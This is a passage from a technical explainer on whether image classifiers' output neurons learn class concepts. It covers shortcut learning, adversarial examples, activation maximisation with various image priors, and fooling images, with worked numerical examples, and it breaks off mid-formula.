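# Do the output neurons of a classifier learn class concepts? What synthesised inputs can and cannot show

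## What would it mean for an output neuron to have learned a class concept?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and passes the result on, usually after one more simple step. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of the research in this field, has 1,000 classes in its most common version. A network for ImageNet therefore ends in 1,000 output neurons, one per class, and the value of the "volcano" neuron is the network's score for "volcano".

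Researchers disagree about what such a neuron responds to. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) assume that a neuron in the top layer usually represents the concept a network has learned. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) conclude that even classifiers with excellent test scores do not learn the concepts that determine the correct label. They compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing but empty façade.

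The disagreement is partly about what "concept" means. Montavon and colleagues count a predicted class as a concept, while Goodfellow and colleagues use the word for whatever makes the label correct. Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures can help show whether the neuron has learned a class concept, but only if the claim is stated so that a picture could be evidence against it.

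### From pixels to a score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The layers of the network turn that list into a shorter one, the features $h$. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, $h$ has 2,048 entries. The output neuron for class $c$ multiplies each feature by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The result $z_c$ is the logit, the raw score for the class. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

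$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take three classes, cow, horse and sheep, with logits 5, 3 and 0. Softmax gives 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%.

Training shows the network labelled images and penalises it by the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. If the image above does show a cow, the loss is about 0.13. The slope of the loss is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the correct logit and $p_k$ with respect to the logit of any other class $k$. So each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others, and these changes shrink as $p_y$ approaches one.

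Adding 10 to all three logits would change neither the probabilities nor the loss, so training constrains the differences between an image's logits but not their overall level. Training lowers the loss by making the cow neuron score higher than the horse and sheep neurons on pictures of cows, and lower than the correct neuron on pictures of horses and sheep. The loss does not depend on which features of the pictures produce those differences.

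### Several rules fit the same data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example of a network that classifies new images well without having learned the shapes that define its classes. They trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between shape and position. It had learned to tell the classes apart by position.

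At least three rules solve the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training images favours one of them, and testing on images from the same source would not reveal which one a network had learned. People call shape the right answer because they expect the task to be about shape. The rule a network learns also depends on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned to judge by position.

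A decision rule like this is called a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails when the object is separated from a cue that usually accompanies it. The cue is called a spurious feature. Position is a toy example; in photographs, the cue is more often a background, such as the grass under a cow.

The rule an output neuron learns also depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. On the standard test set the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation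 rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Some of that rise follows from the low accuracy on ObjectNet, about 26%, since two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. The larger spread in accuracy on pixelated images can't be explained this way. Because the same training recipe produced networks with measurably different rules, any claim about "the cow neuron" should specify which network it belongs to.

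### A claim that evidence can test

In this report, an output neuron has a class concept to the degree that its response tracks class membership. This definition has three requirements, each of which can fail while the others hold.

An output neuron that has learned a class concept responds to members of the class in any pose, colour, setting or type (variety). A separate section covers the geometry behind this intra-class invariance. The neuron's response also stays low when the object is missing, whatever else is in the picture (absence), and does not depend on cues that merely tend to accompany the object (independence). Researchers usually check independence with a correlation shift, which *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes as training on data where the label is correlated with a spurious attribute, then testing on data where that correlation is broken.

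It is hard to tell from a classifier's outputs that a class is absent. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so the class probabilities add up to one even for a photograph of an empty room. Raw logits don't have to add up to one, but training doesn't fix their zero point. A fair test compares a neuron's logit with its values on real members of the class and with the other logits for the same image.

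We would expect three cow neurons to behave differently if one had learned the class concept, another responded to discriminative cues that belong to the animal, such as hide and horns, and the third had learned to use grass as a shortcut.

| New image | Class concept | Discriminative cues (hide, horns) | Shortcut (grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | high | high | high |
| Cow on a beach | high | high | low |
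| Meadow without animals | low | low | high |
| Scraps of cowhide and loose horns on a floor | low | high | low |
| Cow on a beach, hide in shadow, horns out of sight | high | low | low |

Most test photographs of cows resemble the top row, where all the columns agree, so accuracy is weak evidence of what a neuron has learned. Networks do fail in the ways shown in the right-hand column. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that misclassify cows on beaches, and one that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

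The middle column is harder to distinguish from a class concept, because hide and horns do belong to cows. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ask whether an ImageNet network with a "bell pepper" neuron ever learned the whole pepper, or only local cues such as shiny green skin. They also point out that this is hard to answer from photographs alone, because if a picture of a bird on a branch excites a neuron, either the bird or the branch may be responsible. Actual neurons may well mix what the columns describe, so each column represents a tendency.

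### Small changes that flip the answer

Adversarial examples seem to settle whether output neurons learn class concepts. An adversarial example is a real image that someone has deliberately changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the panda illustration in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the altered image looks identical to the original, but the network no longer classifies it as a panda.

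Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they chose, and got AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to classify a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes less than a tenth as large.

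Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w \cdot x$, and each of the $n$ values shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and 150,528 values, the rise is about 10.5, far more than the gap of 2 between cow and horse in the example above. No single pixel changes visibly. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

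That explanation weakens their verdict about concepts. If the weakness comes from adding up very many small contributions, even a simple linear classifier should have it, and adversarial examples did raise the error of their linear classifier in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Adversarial examples therefore refute the strictest version of the claim, that the response follows class membership for every possible array of pixels. They leave open the version worth testing, which is how well the response follows class membership across pictures that a camera might take. They still matter for the method, because a search for images that strongly activate a neuron can exploit the same tiny changes to pixels.

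### Modelling the class and modelling the image

An ordinary classifier is a discriminative model, which estimates $p(\text{class} \mid \text{image})$, the probability of each label given an image. A generative model estimates how probable the images themselves are, either overall, $p(\text{image})$, or within a class, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{class})$. A classifier may need only one reliable difference to tell cows from horses, whereas a generative model of cow images has to capture the animals' legs and proportions as well as the lighting and the grass around them.

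Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(\text{image} \mid \text{class}) \propto p(\text{class} \mid \text{image}) \, p(\text{image})$$

The classifier supplies only the first factor on the right. It can give a very high cow probability to a very improbable image, because its training never penalised that. Producing a picture of a typical cow from a classifier therefore requires another source for $p(\text{image})$, and Montavon and colleagues describe methods that add one. Later sections consider how much of the resulting picture comes from the neuron.

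Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether the difference in objective affects behaviour. Their generative classifier is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, they add noise to it and check which class label helps the model remove that noise best. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds usually match the bird, a standard classifier scored 88.8% on test data like the training data and 32.2% on its worst combination of bird and background. The generative classifier scored 96.8% and 79.4%. On CelebA, where the task is to spot blond hair and the training data contain very few blond men, the standard classifier scored 50.5% on its worst group and the generative classifier scored 69.4%.

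They explain the gap by the slope of the loss. Once the classifier can label most of the training images correctly and confidently from the background alone, the loss on those images flattens, and further training does little to teach it about the bird. A generative model's loss never flattens in this way, because the model can always predict the image a little better.

The comparison is imperfect because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard classifier had 26 million, although larger standard classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. In a text task with identical architectures, the generative version again did better on the worst group, 61.4% to 35.7%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. In a simulation where Li and colleagues made the genuine feature less consistent, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on every measure.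 Modelling the whole image removes one reason a model might learn only a shortcut, but it does not amount to learning a class concept, because the model has to learn the background too.

### The name on the neuron

The people who set up the training chose which output neuron would stand for "cow", and training then adjusted the weights until that neuron scored highest on the images labelled "cow". The star neuron in the toy example was named just as correctly, even though it computed position.

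Geirhos and colleagues report an anecdote, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues draw a rule for machine learning from cases like this: a network should never be credited with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule still applies to recent classifiers. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words what drives a classifier without looking inside it, reports a "daisy" class that depends more on background vegetation than on the form of the flower.

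It is also unclear where a class concept would be, if the network had one. The output neuron only computes a weighted sum of the features $h$, so any information it uses about cows must already be in those features, which are spread over hundreds or thousands of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues studied such features in a digit classifier and in AlexNet. They compared the held-out images that most excited one hidden neuron with those that scored highest on a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Both sets looked equally coherent, with digits that shared a kind of stroke or photographs that shared a theme. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and not in its individual neurons.

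This result comes from inspecting a few rows of pictures by eye. But an output neuron is also a mixture of the features below it, with weights set by training rather than at random. If even random mixtures pick out images with an obvious common theme, then convincing cows among the cow neuron's top-ranked images are weak evidence that the neuron has learned the concept.

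## How are images synthesised to excite an output neuron?

It is rarely clear from a photograph which of its contents excited a neuron, so activation maximisation builds an image from scratch. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the neuron's response, except for remnants of the starting image. Images made this way are mostly unreadable, so nearly every version of the method adds an image prior, which then produces some of what appears in the image.

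### The search, step by step

Activation maximisation uses the same machinery as training. Training relies on backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and applies the procedure to the pixels:

1. Choose a starting image $x_0$, usually random noise or a uniform grey.
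2. Run the network on the current image $x_t$ (the forward pass) and read off the activation $a(x_t)$ of the chosen neuron.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient $\partial a / \partial x_t$. This is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose.
4. Move all the pixel values a small step $\epsilon$ along the gradient: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \partial a / \partial x_t$.
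5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more, passes a chosen threshold, or the allotted number of steps runs out.

The search ends near a local peak, where no small change to the image would raise the activation. A different starting image might lead to a higher peak.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and its name. They looked for

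$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the image as a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Without a limit on length, the search could keep raising the response by turning up the contrast. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and, after every step, rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.

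They tried the method only on hidden neurons, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. Nine random starts per neuron mostly led to the same pattern and nearly the same activation. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron's response is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. Larger networks often behave the same way, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Running the method again therefore rarely shows a second kind of image that excites the same neuron (a later section covers methods for finding these facets).

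Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. In place of the fixed length they used an L2 penalty, which subtracts the squared length of the image from the score:

$$\arg\max_x \; z_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

They had subtracted the average training image from all their training data, so they could start from an image of zeros and add the average back at the end.

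The penalty and the fixed length have much the same effect. If the score were a plain weighted sum $w \cdot x$, the best image would be $w / 2\lambda$ with the penalty and $\rho w / \lVert w \rVert$ with the fixed length. Both are pictures of the weights, and $\lambda$ or $\rho$ sets only the contrast. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so there is no such formula and the search has to be done in steps.

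An L2 penalty is also an image prior, though a very weak one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it amounts to assuming a Gaussian distribution over images, in which each pixel varies around its average independently of its neighbours. Once the average image has been subtracted from a photograph, shuffling the pixels doesn't change its squared length, so the penalty is the same for the photograph and the scrambled version.

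Recent networks need a stronger prior too. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) studied two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, which read handwritten digits with 95.7% and 99.8% accuracy. They searched for inputs to these networks without any image prior, starting from random images. The search produced pictures that look like noise but that the networks assign to the chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9. The next section covers why this happens and how evolutionary search gets similar results without gradients.

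### Logit or probability

The search can aim at the logit $z_c$ or at the softmax probability $p_c$, and the two can lead to different images. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The cow, horse and sheep logits from the previous section show the problem:

| Image | Cow logit | Horse logit | Sheep logit | Cow probability |
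|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 5 | 3 | 0 | 87.6% |
| Horse features suppressed | 4 | −2 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Features shared by cow and horse added | 9 | 10 | 0 | 26.9% |

A search for the highest probability would select the image in the middle row, although it excites the cow neuron less than the starting image does. A search for the highest logit would select the image in the bottom row, which the network labels a horse.

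The bottom row has real counterparts. According to Nguyen and colleagues' survey, maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to produce an image that also strongly excites the neuron for "impala", another antelope. An image may also raise all the logits together, since training does not fix their overall level. Anyone who reports the logit of a synthesised image should therefore report the rival logits as well.

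Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability. The resulting images were "not visually prominent", which they took as support for using the logit. But the gradient of the probability suggests another explanation:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

With 1,000 classes, $p_c$ is around 0.001 for a starting image that resembles nothing in particular. The factor in front of the bracket then shrinks the gradient about a thousandfold, so the search makes little progress. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this numerical problem, rather than the inclusion of other classes, spoiled the early attempts. Maximising $\log p_c$ removes the factor and keeps the bracket, and they report that it works well in practice.

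Neither the logit nor the probability is always the better target. An image that maximises the logit contains whatever excites the neuron, including features that similar classes share. An image that maximises the probability tends to emphasise features that distinguish the class from others. If maximising the probability of "African elephant" produced little except large ears, the choice of target would be partly responsible, so the image would be poor evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to the rest of the elephant. Most published work uses the logit.

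### A mower on grass

An invented example shows what a prior can do to the result. Suppose the logit of a lawn-mower neuron depends on only two features of an image: $m$, how clearly it shows the shape of a mower, and $g$, how much grass it shows. In photographs both run from 0 to 1. The neuron has learned to rely mostly on the grass:

$$z = 1 \cdot m + 3 \cdot g$$

With the penalty $0.5 \lVert x \rVert^2$, the search maximises $m + 3g - 0.5(m^2 + g^2)$. The gradient is $(1 - m, \; 3 - g)$, which is zero at $(1, 3)$. The table shows a search with step size 0.5 that starts from an empty image, first with no limit on the features and then with both held between 0 and 1.

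| Step | $(m, g)$ without limits | $(m, g)$ held between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (0.75, 2.25) | (0.75, 1) |
| 3 | (0.875, 2.625) | (0.875, 1) |
| End | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |

The unlimited search ends with three times as much grass as any photograph could show. The result doesn't look like a photograph, but its proportions of grass and mower match the neuron's weights exactly. The limited search ends with a perfect mower on a full lawn, which looks like a good picture of the class but doesn't show that grass counts three times as much as the mower.

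Synthesis would produce the same picture for a neuron with the weights reversed, 3 for the mower and 1 for the grass, and for any neuron whose two weights are both at least 1. The original and reversed neurons also both reach a logit of 4, so the logit doesn't distinguish them either. A picture of a mower without grass would distinguish them, because it scores 1 for the original neuron and 3 for the reversed one.

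In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) argue that grass in an image synthesised for the mower neuron is better evidence that the neuron responds to grass than grass in a photograph is. The invented example supports a weaker version of this claim, because the grass appears when its weight is positive, but the image gives little indication of how large the weight is. Even the weaker version assumes that the image prior would have allowed a mower without grass.

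### Smoothness penalties

The oldest image priors are handwritten rules, most of which target the fine-grained noise that unconstrained searches produce. A common one, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts the total from the objective. Another method blurs the image slightly at every step, and a third shifts, rotates or rescales it at random, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several penalties designed to work together, because earlier images had been hard to recognise.

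Smoothness rules that penalise fine detail suppress real edges along with the noise, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Some researchers therefore blur the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still appear if successive steps keep pushing towards it.

These rules barely limit how the parts of an image fit together. An image for the "bell pepper" neuron can show several fragments of pepper scattered over the frame, because each fragment is smooth enough on its own. The neuron may have learned only local cues such as shiny skin, but Nguyen and colleagues' survey offers another explanation. The search can raise the activation more easily by adding another patch of skin than by assembling a whole pepper, which requires coordinated changes to pixels all over the image. With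 a hand-made prior, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Searching the code of a generator

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues used a second network, a generator $G$, to produce the images. The generator turns a list of numbers, the code $y$, into an image, and the search changes the code instead of the pixels. They took the generator from earlier work, in which researchers had trained it to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The training rewarded the generator for matching the original image, for matching the features that CaffeNet computes from that image, and for producing images that another network, trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs, classified as real.

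The objective is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \big( z_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

In each step, backpropagation carries the gradient from the logit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. As written, the penalty here is on the unsquared length of the code, whereas Simonyan and colleagues penalised the squared length of the image.

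Nguyen and colleagues also clipped every entry of the code to the range from 0 to $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that entry across real photographs. Zero is a natural lower limit because the neurons in that layer never output negative values. They report that clipping substantially improved the images. Like the limit in the mower example, it stops the search from using far more of any ingredient than photographs contain.

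The choice of code also affects the image. Generators that used codes from CaffeNet's third or fifth layer produced images made mostly of repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth layer gave coherent objects. The team suggests that each entry of a lower-layer code controls only a small patch, so the search has to adjust many patches separately, and no entry represents, say, whether the image contains one robin or four. Because the classifier was the same in all these trials, neither a single well-formed robin nor a set of scattered fragments is enough to show whether the robin neuron depends on the bird's overall form.

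The team chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image excited the neuron and how recognisable it was, so this selection favours good-looking images but not strong responses. Image quality dropped when they applied the same generator to GoogLeNet, which is built differently from CaffeNet, and dropped further with ResNet-50. Either the generator works best with its own parent network, or the search works less well in deeper networks, and their results don't show which. A later section examines the controls they ran to separate the neuron's contribution from the generator's.

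### Fixing the frequencies

Fel and colleagues wanted readable images from large modern networks without a trained generator. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the frame to fine ones a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude, its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

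$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. Fel and colleagues kept the phases free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

They had noticed that an older method, which boosts the coarse waves but lets the search alter every magnitude, failed on newer networks. Its images for a vision transformer, averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, contained far more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this excess in images for older networks such as VGG.

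MACO permits any arrangement of shapes, as long as the overall mix of coarse and fine detail matches that of an average photograph. Nothing in the method specifies what a cow or a mower looks like. But it rules out images with a different mix, even if the neuron would respond more strongly to them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image might have to depart from the natural mix to expose a spurious feature.

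At each step, MACO crops the image at random and adds a little noise, so that only patterns that survive both can grow. With all of MACO's constraints in place, the images for one transformer reached an average logit of about 5. The average rose to 8.2 without the cropping and 11.7 without the cropping or noise, but the images also moved further from real photographs of the class, as measured in the network's inner layers. A natural-looking image usually produces a much weaker response than the strongest one available.

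MACO's images carry some information about output neurons. Fel and colleagues showed 174 people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would excite a given output neuron more. People who had seen MACO's images for that neuron chose correctly more often than people who had seen images from the older method. People who had seen the older images had no statistically detectable advantage over people who had seen no images.

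### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising the output neuron's activation. To visualise a class, it records the activations that randomly selected photographs of the class produce in several layers, then adjusts a synthesised image until its activations have a similar distribution. For each channel (one feature measured at every position in the image), it sorts the values from the synthesised image and those from the photographs separately, and penalises the squared differences between the two sorted lists. Because sorting discards positions, the penalty controls how much of each feature the image contains but not where it is. Covering the image in stripes therefore increases the penalty, unless stripes also cover real photographs of the class. This discourages the repeated patterns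 that other methods produce.

ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of the MACO images. CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, recognised the class in 66.6% of the images, close to its 69.1% for real photographs and far above its 12.9% for MACO images. The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' test, in which six other classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a different ResNet. The two teams used different networks and probably different image sizes, so the gap may reflect differences in settings as much as differences in methods.

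High recognition scores are weak evidence about the output neuron. In the basic version of VITAL for classes, the penalty compares only layers below the output, so it doesn't depend on the output neuron's weights. If the reference photographs show mowers on lawns, the synthesised image will show a mower on a lawn, even if the mower neuron gives grass no weight. The image therefore shows which features the network computes from photographs of the class, but not which of those features the neuron uses.

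Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for hidden neurons, where matching would bring in grass that happens to surround the animals. To address it, they multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target neuron's response. For a neuron that detects ears, this reduces the influence of channels that respond to the background. In an appendix, they also apply relevance scores to output neurons. That version is better for studying a class concept because it takes the neuron's weights into account again, but it depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores.

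### Sampling instead of maximising

Diffusion models, which can also generate new images from pure noise, are the strongest image priors in use. One way to apply them is to search for a text prompt whose images excite the neuron. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that this limits the search to images a prompt can produce. They expect this limit to matter less for output neurons, whose classes have names, than for hidden neurons, which may respond to something that no phrase describes.

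They also object to looking for a single best image, whatever the prior, because the most probable outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has around 600 heads. Similarly, the image with the best combination of activation and prior may look unlike almost all the images that excite the neuron.

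Their alternative is to draw many images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images, $s(x)$ is the response under study and $\beta$ sets how much the response counts. With $\beta = 0$ the samples are ordinary images, and as $\beta$ grows they concentrate on the strongest responses. Among all distributions with the same average response, this one stays closest to $p(x)$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If $s(x)$ is the log probability of a class and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes Bayes' rule from the previous section, and the samples are what the classifier and the image prior together imply about pictures of that class.

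To draw a sample, Zhou and colleagues run the diffusion model as usual, but at each step they compute the gradient of $s$ for the model's current estimate of the finished image and push the half-finished image in that direction. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a forerunner from 2017 that combined a step towards the class, a step towards realistic images and a small amount of random noise to keep the results varied.

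In the mower example, sampling can reveal what the limited search missed. Suppose 20% of natural images show a lawn without a mower, 1% a mower on a lawn, 1% a mower indoors, and 78% neither. With $\beta = 1$ and the logit as the response, the shares change as follows.

| Image | Share of natural images | Logit | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 0 | 14.5% |
| Mower indoors | 1% | 1 | 0.5% |
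| Lawn without a mower | 20% | 3 | 74.8% |
| Mower on a lawn | 1% | 4 | 10.2% |

Three quarters of the samples are empty lawns, which shows that the neuron relies on grass. With the weights reversed, empty lawns would make up only 26% of the samples, even though both neurons have the same best image. The shares also depend on how common lawns were to begin with, so they are informative only when compared with the shares among samples drawn at $\beta = 0$.

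The method may not work this neatly on real output neurons, because Zhou and colleagues tested it on features extracted from an inner layer of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and not on class neurons. For 100 such features, four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a prompt-based method, at similar levels of activation. Images could still score highly if they conveyed the wrong meaning, because the ratings measured only clarity. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a prior built from natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

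## Why does the search often end in images that people cannot recognise?

Without an image prior, activation maximisation usually produces noise or an abstract pattern, yet the classifier assigns the result to the chosen class with near certainty. The output neuron may never have learned what the object looks like. But the search may also be the cause, because nothing keeps it close to real photographs, or people may fail to see patterns that really do go with the class.

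Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made the problem famous with their experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They coined "fooling image" for an image that people cannot recognise but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence (softmax probability). They tested AlexNet and LeNet, a small network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of handwritten digits.

### Evolution instead of gradients

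Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's class probabilities, not its gradients. The algorithm keeps one champion image for each class. At each step it picks a champion at random, makes a randomly altered copy and runs the copy through the network. The copy replaces the champion of any class for which it gets a higher probability.

Nguyen and colleagues stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding holds three colour numbers for every pixel of a 256 by 256 image. These numbers start as random noise and change independently. The pattern-based encoding holds a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its units apply simple functions, such as a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate, which makes the image symmetrical, or a sine wave of the vertical coordinate,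 which repeats a pattern from top to bottom. A single mutation can therefore change the whole image in a coordinated way.

CPPNs can produce recognisable images. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred some by choosing which images would reproduce, and AlexNet's top label for these was often related to the name the breeder had given. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that evolution would also produce recognisable images when AlexNet's outputs, rather than people's choices, guided the selection, but it mostly didn't.

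| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | pattern-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | pattern-based | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real ImageNet photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The typical pattern-based image therefore scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph.

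The low figure for the direct encoding reflects the length of the search rather than resistance to noise, and even there 45 classes reached 99% confidence. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a similar median, 25.89%, with about 8,000 tries per class. With 50,000 tries the median rose to 99.91%. Nguyen and colleagues also reached 99.99% without evolution, by following the gradient from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, and the resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable.

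These figures are probabilities, which depend on the rival logits as well as on the neuron's own. That may be why confidence was lowest for the many dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that evolution had trouble finding an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel and low for another. (Their other explanation is that the network had seen more cats and dogs and was therefore harder to fool.)

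### Transfer and retraining

Fooling images depend partly on something that networks trained on the same photographs share, and partly on quirks of the particular network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on one copy of AlexNet and tested them on a second copy that differed only in its random starting weights. The two copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes, but both gave at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on the label for around 19% of images.

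The team also tried to fix this by adding a class for fooling images and training a new network. On ImageNet they added 9,000 such images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On digits, retraining didn't help. The team repeated the process until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but newly evolved images still had a median confidence above 97% on 12 of the 14 retrained networks.

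The improvement on ImageNet is weaker evidence about the class neurons than it appears. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images, which people can recognise, into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the CPPN style, which is easier to distinguish from photographs than from pen strokes. Its "baseball" neuron may still not have needed a whole baseball to respond.

### Parts without a whole

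Many of the pattern-based images show some feature of their class once one knows what to look for. The starfish image has orange against the blue of water, the baseball image has red stitching on white, and the remote control is a grid of buttons. Images for the digit 1 tend to contain vertical bars. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class, not all the features of a typical member.

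The feature often appears many times in one image. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence in many images dropped slightly, so the repetition was not just a by-product of using CPPNs. They inferred that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects. They argue that a network that had learned global structure should be less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears, because photographs rarely contain that many.

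This inference matters a great deal for class concepts, since a neuron that ignores how the parts fit together would respond to scraps of cowhide on a floor. But it doesn't follow from the experiment. Take an invented baseball neuron with the logit

$$z = 6s + t$$

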